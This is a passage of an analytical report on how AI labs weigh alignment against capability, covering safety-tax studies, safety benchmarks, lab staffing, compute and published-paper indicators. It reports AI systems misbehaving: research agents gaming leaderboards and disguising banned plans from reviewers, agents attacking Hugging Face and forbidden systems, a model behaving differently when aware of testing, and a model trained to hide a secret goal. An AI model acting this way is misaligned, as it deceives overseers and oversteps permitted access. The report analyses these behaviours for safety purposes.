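Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training. The researchers suspect this is because a related DeepSeek model generated the SafeChain answers, so the training barely changed its writing style. Its harmful answers also fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

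These losses are real, but they come from a crude training method. Huang and colleagues ran safety training as a separate stage after reasoning training had finished. DeepSeek says, in a passage they quote, that the last stage of R1's training worked on harmlessness and reasoning together. The test also measures refusal, which is closer to a safeguard than to alignment. One of the "harmful" questions asks for the f-word in Spanish, and answering it would not show that a model had escaped its developer's control.

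Later researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* lists several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. This is hard to reconcile with DirectRefusal, which had the shortest reasoning and the largest loss. Perhaps using identical reasoning every time did more damage than keeping it short. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains on rewards that a program can verify.

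*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the safety tax but leave a slight loss. But the survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes part of the conclusion. The definition in *SAVeR²* is better because it allows the tax to be zero.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

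A more recent study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for fixes that limit capability loss from the start. The researchers worked through Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

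The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power seeking, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It could see the other agents' results before trying again.

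The evaluator scored each method by the share of the safety gap it closed, (new score − old score) / (1 − old score), where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise this share on three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

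Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average proposal from experienced safety researchers. Chen and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

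Anthropic's post says all this happened "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows some losses. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the chosen method left scores level or higher for eight of the ten failures. On school mathematics it did so for seven, but the fix for reward hacking lowered the score by ten points and the fix for social bias lowered it by five. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, scores fell for all ten. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, including deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

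Those methods passed because the capability check rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

Any one of these falls could be chance, but ten out of ten is hard to explain that way. If nothing had really changed, the chance of ten falls would be about one in 1,024. The true odds are less extreme because the ten cases share five starting models, and so share any luck in the original scores. I think the falls are mostly real, because the agents were searching for the highest safety score and were allowed to lose up to a dozen points of instruction-following, so they would probably lose some.

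The study's agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, while its human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding the training chips. A lab that can use such agents needs fewer researcher hours to fix a known fault, which weakens the argument that it can't spare the people.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the test covered only the ten failures, so Sonnet 5 did not reproduce all of Anthropic's process.

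All of this depends on having a benchmark for the failure. If a model pursues a hidden goal, or misbehaves once in a million tasks, the agents have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which automated research on questions that are hard for people to check contains unnoticed errors, and a lab becomes confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability when failures take days of work to show up, because each experiment would take far longer.

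### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

To measure how much capability a model loses to alignment work, a lab needs an alignment test that doesn't mainly reward capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how many safety benchmarks meet that condition. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected scores for 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable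 models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
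| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, unclear questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. A lab that used it to measure alignment would be measuring capability a second time, and would therefore find almost no conflict between alignment and capability.

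Much of the pattern reflects the difference between recognising wrong behaviour and avoiding it. More capable models are better at recognising what most people consider wrong, which ETHICS tests, but they were more likely to do it in the MACHIAVELLI games. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement. Small changes in a test can also affect the correlation, which was 76.8% on BBQ's clear questions, where the passage supplies the missing fact, and −37.3% on its unclear ones. Ren and colleagues add that Google DeepMind and other developers had been reporting the clear version as a safety result.

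Ren and colleagues treat the negative figures as good news, since nobody can present a larger model as progress on those tests. But the figures also show a real conflict. Among these models, which included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, those made more capable by the usual methods tended to flatter users more. A lab that wanted to avoid this had to work on flattery separately.

A benchmark that mostly tracks capability across models can still show whether a training method changed one model whose capability stayed the same. Ren and colleagues, who compared different models, make this point about a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Similarly, human preference tracks capability across most chat models, but alignment training can still shift it, as when people preferred InstructGPT to a far larger model.

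Later tests separate the two better. In 2025, several members of the same team published MASK, a benchmark meant to distinguish honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. The automated researchers trained against MASK when they worked on deception.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 open models by how often attacks on them succeeded. The three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning makes a model safer, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose models gave more harmful answers after reasoning training. A more likely explanation for the Huawei result is that the developers of those three models had also put more work into safety. Huang's experiment is better evidence about reasoning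 training alone because it used the same starting model each time. The Huawei study also reports that later training and copying from a larger model may make models less safe.

### When pursuing a score makes a model worse behaved

Training to raise scores can also damage alignment. In Huang's first model, reasoning training raised the average score by 23 points and the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Across the three models, larger gains on GPQA came with larger rises in harmful answers. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the damage here was probably due to forgetting, since the worked solutions used in training contained no refusals.

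Reward hacking does a different sort of damage, because it teaches the model that getting round an obstacle earns as much reward as solving the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related explanation for misbehaviour in coding, attributing it mostly to the model being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Such a model might take a password it comes across, or report success too early.

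The automated researchers did some of this themselves while working on alignment, with no reason to cheat except an alignment leaderboard. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, a smaller-scale version of publishing the best of many variants. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Only the repeat submissions ever achieved anything, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

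Labs most need to know whether a habit learned on one task spreads to others. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It gave models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier way to the answer in a part of the system they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden part in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

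OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when training Astra on other tasks, but did not train it on traps like this one. If so, good conduct carried over to a new situation, and a lab can prevent some of this damage by checking how a model earns its reward. The evidence is indirect, because Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. OpenAI also says a zero here does not show that Astra would respect every limit.

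### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the most useful recent example of alignment and capability improving together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it better aligned than Sol and describes changes throughout its training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested both models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely.

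Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. Users get both models with a confirmation policy, an instruction on when to ask before acting, which lowered the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy made little difference to Astra, which seems to have already learned most of the behaviour it requires. With the policy in place, the improvement from Sol to Astra is smaller but still large.

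Astra also did better than Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% in about 75 minutes for Sol. Alignment training may still have reduced Astra's capability. To measure any loss, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version trained with the same compute but no alignment training, which might have scored, say, 75%. It has published no such comparison. The results do show that any loss was small enough for ordinary progress to offset it.

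Outside testers were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets it should not have attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

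OpenAI's overview also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The company now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misalignment, including customers' use, at what it calls "significant compute cost". None of Astra's benchmark scores reflect this extra compute, which OpenAI must supply for as long as customers use the model.

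## How to tell what a lab prioritises

Labs rarely publish how much compute or how many people they give to alignment, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can count safety staff, read job adverts, collect companies' statements about compute, count published papers or ask experts to grade the labs. In the invented case, a good indicator would distinguish the lab that released snapshot A on time from the one that released the better-behaved snapshot B.

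### Safety staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion column, carried by Mint, put the number of people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at 373. That is about 3.4% of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees. The labs had declined to give figures, and the columnist had asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate, which it made by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work.

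The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. It does not give Anthropic's total headcount, so readers cannot work out what share of the company's staff this is or compare that share with other labs'.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people who report flaws for a reward, and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but it will have missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. The count also covers people who work on security and on protecting users' mental health, so the number of alignment researchers must be lower than 373, and nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

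The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If a lab with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 500 salespeople, safety's share falls from 5% to 4%. A fairer comparison would be with the technical staff who build the models. If half of the 11,000 employees are technical, including all 373 safety staff, safety's share of technical staff is about 6.8%.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. This is plausible, because an engineer who changes a reward so that a coding model stops hiding failed tests is doing alignment work, whatever her job title. But all three companies again declined to provide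 their own numbers, and only they could settle the question.

Counting safety staff has since become harder at OpenAI. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The merger might give safety staff more influence over training or make it easier to move them to other work, and a headcount can't show which. The figure for Anthropic also predates the staff transfers to safety projects that the company announced in November 2026.

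Headcount is a poor guide to results. According to the column, about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of its work on protein folding, and one person was the main author of Claude's constitution. The columnist argues that companies get a lot of credit for small efforts. But the protein work won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize, so a dozen people can achieve a great deal if the company gives them what they need.

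### Job adverts

A company's public careers page shows where it wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the leading labs' open roles in early March 2026 by category for Epoch AI. They found that sales had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
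| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Part of that: helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was therefore advertising four sales roles for every research role, and Anthropic about 2.6. The numbers of openings are small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its list, which implies roughly 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research and 200 in sales.

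The job adverts don't show that Anthropic cares more about research, or that neither company cares much about it. Denain and Hutcheson point out that an advert shows a job a company wants to fill, and that one listing might produce ten hires or none. A lab that already has the researchers it wants and now needs salespeople would post the same adverts as a lab that has lost interest in research.

Differences in how companies are organised can also distort comparisons between labs. Google's existing sales force sells Gemini, so DeepMind's job adverts reveal little about sales. Counting adverts would therefore make DeepMind look more devoted to research than its rivals merely because it belongs to a larger company. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, work that other labs tend to outsource or advertise less openly.

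The main problem for alignment is that Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety roles separately, so the 12% and 7% for research include people hired to make models better at coding. Individual job adverts are more informative about alignment. Anthropic, for example, was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments and for Universes, a team that builds very realistic long tasks for training agents. OpenAI was hiring researchers for a team that trains models with simulators and synthetic feedback.

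People who help decide what a model gets rewarded for affect its conduct at least as much as most people with "safety" in their title. It would be a good sign if a job advert for this work listed looking for reward hacking among the duties, and a weak bad sign if it mentioned only benchmark scores, since adverts leave out a lot.

### Compute

Compute is the most direct indicator, but only the lab knows how it uses its chips. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI.

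In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on the long-term dangers of very advanced AI. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The column in Mint describes this as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which is how people often remember it, but the difference between the two amounts grows as a lab adds compute. If a lab has 100 units of compute when it makes the promise and doubles its compute every year, it has 800 units three years later. A fifth of its current compute would then be 160 units, but a fifth of what it had at the start is still 20, or 2.5% of the total.

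The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reported that the team had disbanded and that OpenAI said it was spreading the work across the company. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

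Leike is a good witness because he led the team, knew what it received, and gave up his job before criticising the company. But he didn't give a figure, and researchers with a generous allocation can also run short of chips. OpenAI's promise of computing power was also badly designed, with a four-year deadline and no yearly minimum. The company could give the team very little in the first year and still claim that the rest was coming. Once the team had gone, it was unclear who was supposed to receive the remainder.

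OpenAI very likely has records that would show what it prioritises. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that its researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often had requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT.

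Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this. He told the newspaper that "long-term, foundational research" still took up most of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be true, since research on better language models can be long-term and also help ChatGPT. The research Chen described includes OpenAI's work towards an automated researcher, which is mainly capability work, so his statement doesn't show how much compute goes to alignment.

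Chen was more specific in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Chen said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, and that it now monitored every training run as well as its released models.

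Monitoring could account for all of that. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, had reported OpenAI's own estimate in August. If the 20% is added to the compute used by the work OpenAI monitors, and that work takes up half of the company's compute, monitoring uses 10% of the total, which is everything Chen described even at the top of his range. If the monitored work takes up a quarter, monitoring uses 5%, which leaves between 0% and 5% of the total for other safety work, including alignment research. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may not share a basis, but it is a reason not to read Chen's number as a budget for alignment research. Monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves, but it does not make the model less inclined to misbehave.

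Chen also described a change without giving the starting point. Going from 1% to 8% would transform a safety programme, while going from 15% to 22% would be a modest expansion. OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models, so the chips used for that training were easy to reassign. According to a New York Times report mentioned in the interview, employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training. The company provided the compute after the attack, when it was under public pressure to do so.

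Even so, Chen's figure is better evidence than a headcount, because he said OpenAI gave up some of its training to provide the compute. He also said OpenAI would not give up so much that it fell far behind the frontier.

### Published papers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counts the labs' safety papers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The count includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, such as interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out capability research, papers on hallucinations (confident false statements) and model cards.

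| Safety papers | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

The institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic's lead comes entirely from 2025, because DeepMind had published more up to the end of 2024. At the rate of the first five months of 2026, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers that year, DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12, which would nearly close the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind.

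Small changes over time may not mean much, because different people compiled different parts of the list. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman collected papers up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch, and the institute's staff added later ones. The staff also searched for papers from the Chinese labs, xAI and Mistral. If the list shows zero papers for one of these labs, the staff may have missed a few or judged them irrelevant, but they are unlikely to have left out forty.

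*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) gives a very different picture. It measures the share of each lab's publications that concern safety, whereas the institute counts the number. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a Gemini model classify each one by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time. The share was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. At Anthropic, Finke found a "very robust downwards trend", and he concluded that the company's reputation for safety comes mostly from 2023.

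That conclusion is weak because, as a reader of Finke's cross-post pointed out, Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that he would need a second version to include it. OpenAI started its own alignment blog in December 2025, so a later count that looked only at main company blogs would undercount safety posts from both companies.

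Another reader raised a problem that a better search wouldn't fix. Labs publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. They are more willing to publish safety work and, at DeepMind, work on biology or physics. The share of a lab's published work that concerns safety therefore depends heavily on what the lab keeps secret, and it would rise if the lab stopped publishing capability research, even if its priorities stayed the same.

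A falling share at Anthropic is also compatible with the institute's rising count. Suppose a company publishes 10 items in one year, 7 of them on safety, and 50 items two years later, 20 of them on safety. Its safety work has nearly tripled, but the share has dropped from 70% to 40%. Finke himself suggests that the product side of Anthropic may simply have become more vocal. By 2025 the company was selling far more and had more products to write about.

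The institute's count is the better of the two measures because it doesn't depend on how much a lab writes about everything else. But it still counts a two-week experiment and a two-year project as one paper each. It also depends on whether labs let their researchers publish. Finke mentions that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind report more difficulty getting resources or approval to publish, which would lower DeepMind's count even if the research continued.

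### The AI Safety Index

The same institute also asks experts to grade the labs. Its index for summer 2026, published in July, covers nine companies, chosen partly by their rank on the Arena leaderboard. Institute staff gathered evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Five are AI researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode.

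Each domain grade is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain grades, on the American scale where A is 4 and F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
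| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

These grades come from the index's table. The summary text differs in two places, where OpenAI's overall grade is C+ and the highest grade for existential safety is C−.

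Existential safety is the domain closest to alignment research. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical research and its support for outside researchers. No company scored above D+, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the same grade. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the top three companies. Those three did better than the rest mainly because of their own research and their support for outside research.

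Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI therefore comes from other domains. If the letter grades are converted back into points, Anthropic is ahead by 1.0 on governance, 0.7 on current harms, 0.6 on information sharing and 0.4 on safety frameworks, and the companies are level on the other two. Almost 60% of the difference comes from governance and information sharing, which cover things like legal structure, whistleblower protection and whether a company publishes its system prompts. These are worth having, but someone who reads the overall grade as a measure of alignment research will think the two companies are further apart on it than the reviewers did.

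Some of the indicators are odd. In the information sharing domain, the institute records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could do excellent alignment research and still think that policy is mistaken. Another indicator in the same domain is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

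These two indicators probably have little direct effect on a company's score. Reviewers could weight indicators as they liked, but with equal weights these two would make up a fifth of one domain, or a thirtieth of the overall score. A company that went from the worst to the best mark on both would gain about 0.13 points. That could reorder Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart, but it could not close the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

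The questionnaire may have a larger indirect effect, because reviewers also used the answers as evidence in other domains. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied and hold the top five places, while the four companies that didn't reply hold the bottom four. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may improve a company's grades, but the index doesn't show which explanation is right.

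The institute acknowledges that it has to assume company reports are true. When asked about emergencies, Z.ai ticked all five measures, including a drill in the past year and a tested way to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked none, and instead described their arrangements or linked to documents. Judged by these answers alone, Z.ai is the best prepared of the three, although it has not published a safety framework. The index lists incident response among Z.ai's strengths. But reviewers did not always rely on what companies reported. They gave OpenAI a higher grade for frameworks than Google DeepMind, even though Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework and OpenAI said only that implementation was in progress.

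Reviewers also mark companies down for pursuing an approach they think is wrong. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another doubted that alignment should be the main strategy at all, because some of the worst harm so far came from chatbots that were too agreeable. This report counts a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions as misaligned, so part of that dispute is about the definition of alignment. A lab that put half its staff on interpretability would be prioritising alignment research very highly, but the first reviewer might still give it a poor grade.

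Finally, the grades are less current than they appear, because the evidence stops about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executive summary ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for more kinds of risk than the others. Reviewers who knew about the attack might have given OpenAI less credit for the range of its testing.

### Where the indicators agree

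Anthropic ranks first by both paper count and expert grades. DeepMind is second by papers and OpenAI is second by grades, so their order is unsettled. Both measures put these three companies well ahead of the rest and give xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral almost no credit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute's reviewers had the paper count when they graded existential safety, and both measures favour companies that are open about their work. DeepSeek may do safety work that it doesn't publish. Such work seems very unlikely to bring it level with the leading three, but nobody outside the company can rule that out.

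The adverts in Denain and Hutcheson and the falling share in Finke also suggest that Anthropic's commercial side has grown faster than its research. If so, the company could still be doing more alignment research than ever, but more people there would now depend on the next launch.

None of the five indicators shows whether a lab will accept a worse score or a later launch because of what its alignment researchers find. The hypothetical lab that released snapshot A would do well on most of them. It publishes forty alignment papers a year, twice Anthropic's highest annual total in the institute's count. Its alignment team would show up on LinkedIn, and reviewers would praise it for admitting in its system card that the model conceals failed tests in 5% of long tasks. The lab that released snapshot B published nothing, so it would get an F for information sharing.

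Two disclosures would help more than better versions of these counts. One is the share of research compute that goes to alignment research, reported every quarter with monitoring listed separately. OpenAI could probably calculate this from its credit system. The other is a list of each time an alignment result changed which model a lab released or when it was released, including what the lab gave up as a result. Labs sometimes announce such delays, but they choose which ones to announce.

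## How the labs differ in organisation and research

Other clues to a lab's priorities are what it says alignment is for, where its alignment researchers sit in the organisation, what they study, and who can stop a release. In the invented case of snapshot A, the head of the alignment team found the fault eleven days before launch but had no power to delay it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published enough to answer most of this. The other labs have published much less.

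### Anthropic

Anthropic says that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three possibilities. If alignment is easy, the remaining dangers are mostly misuse and social disruption. If it is hard but possible, researchers have to find methods that work before models become too capable. If it is close to impossible, the research should produce evidence of that so that Anthropic can warn everyone else, although the same evidence would mean that the company should stop making its own product.

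Anthropic's alignment researchers work in separate teams. One of them, Alignment Science, studies how to supervise and test models, and Jan Leike has helped lead it since he left OpenAI in 2024. Another, led by co-founder Chris Olah, works on interpretability. In 2025 that team traced how a Claude model wrote rhyming verse and found that it had chosen the rhyme before starting the line. The same method might one day detect more worrying plans.

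Several of the company's best-known experiments use models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and checked whether other people could find it. They wrote fake documents stating that the programs that score a model's answers in training give higher scores to answers with odd features, such as chocolate in every recipe. They trained the model on these documents, rewarded it for including some of the features, and trained it to deny having any such aim. The model also began to include features from the documents that nobody had rewarded, apparently because it had learned a general goal of producing whatever the programs score highly.

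Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The winners could search the training data and find the fake documents, an advantage they might lack in real life because a goal that a model picks up by accident doesn't come from planted documents. The experiment is better evidence that access matters, since testers who see only the finished product can miss something that testers with the weights and data find.

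Anthropic now audits its models for alignment before release, and in October 2025 it published Petri, a tool that automates part of this auditing. One model tests another in many simulated conversations, and a third grades them.

Management decides whether to release a model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy), the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the protections are good enough. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

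The unusual part of this arrangement is the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but can choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. They don't approve individual models and have little influence over any particular release. If they thought the company was releasing dangerous models, they could choose directors who would replace the chief executive, but this would probably take far longer than a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

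### OpenAI

OpenAI describes alignment as one layer of protection among several. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explains that it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depends on isolated computers and monitoring at that stage and trains its frontier models without live internet access. A model then needs a safety review before it goes to OpenAI's staff and another before it goes to customers. Alignment matters more as the model gets more access, because on this view its purpose is to let a company safely give its models more freedom.

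OpenAI's broader purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The removal proves little, and OpenAI's reporting lines, which it changed several times in 2026, are better evidence.

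Johannes Heidecke ran safety systems at OpenAI until July, covering model alignment, the rules used in rewards, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The company then put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment and a vice-president of research. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to her. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. In a memo that WIRED obtained, the research chief Mark Chen wrote that demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them on much shorter cycles.

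A dispute followed in August over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI preparedness team*. But the two sides largely agree on the new arrangement. Different senior people are responsible for biological, cyber and other risks, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Constantin objects that no single team now has a view of all the risks. Jain presumably does, but she also has many other responsibilities.

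OpenAI's closure of its seven-member Mission Alignment team in February 2026 mattered less for alignment than the team's name suggests. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission. OpenAI moved the members to other jobs, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

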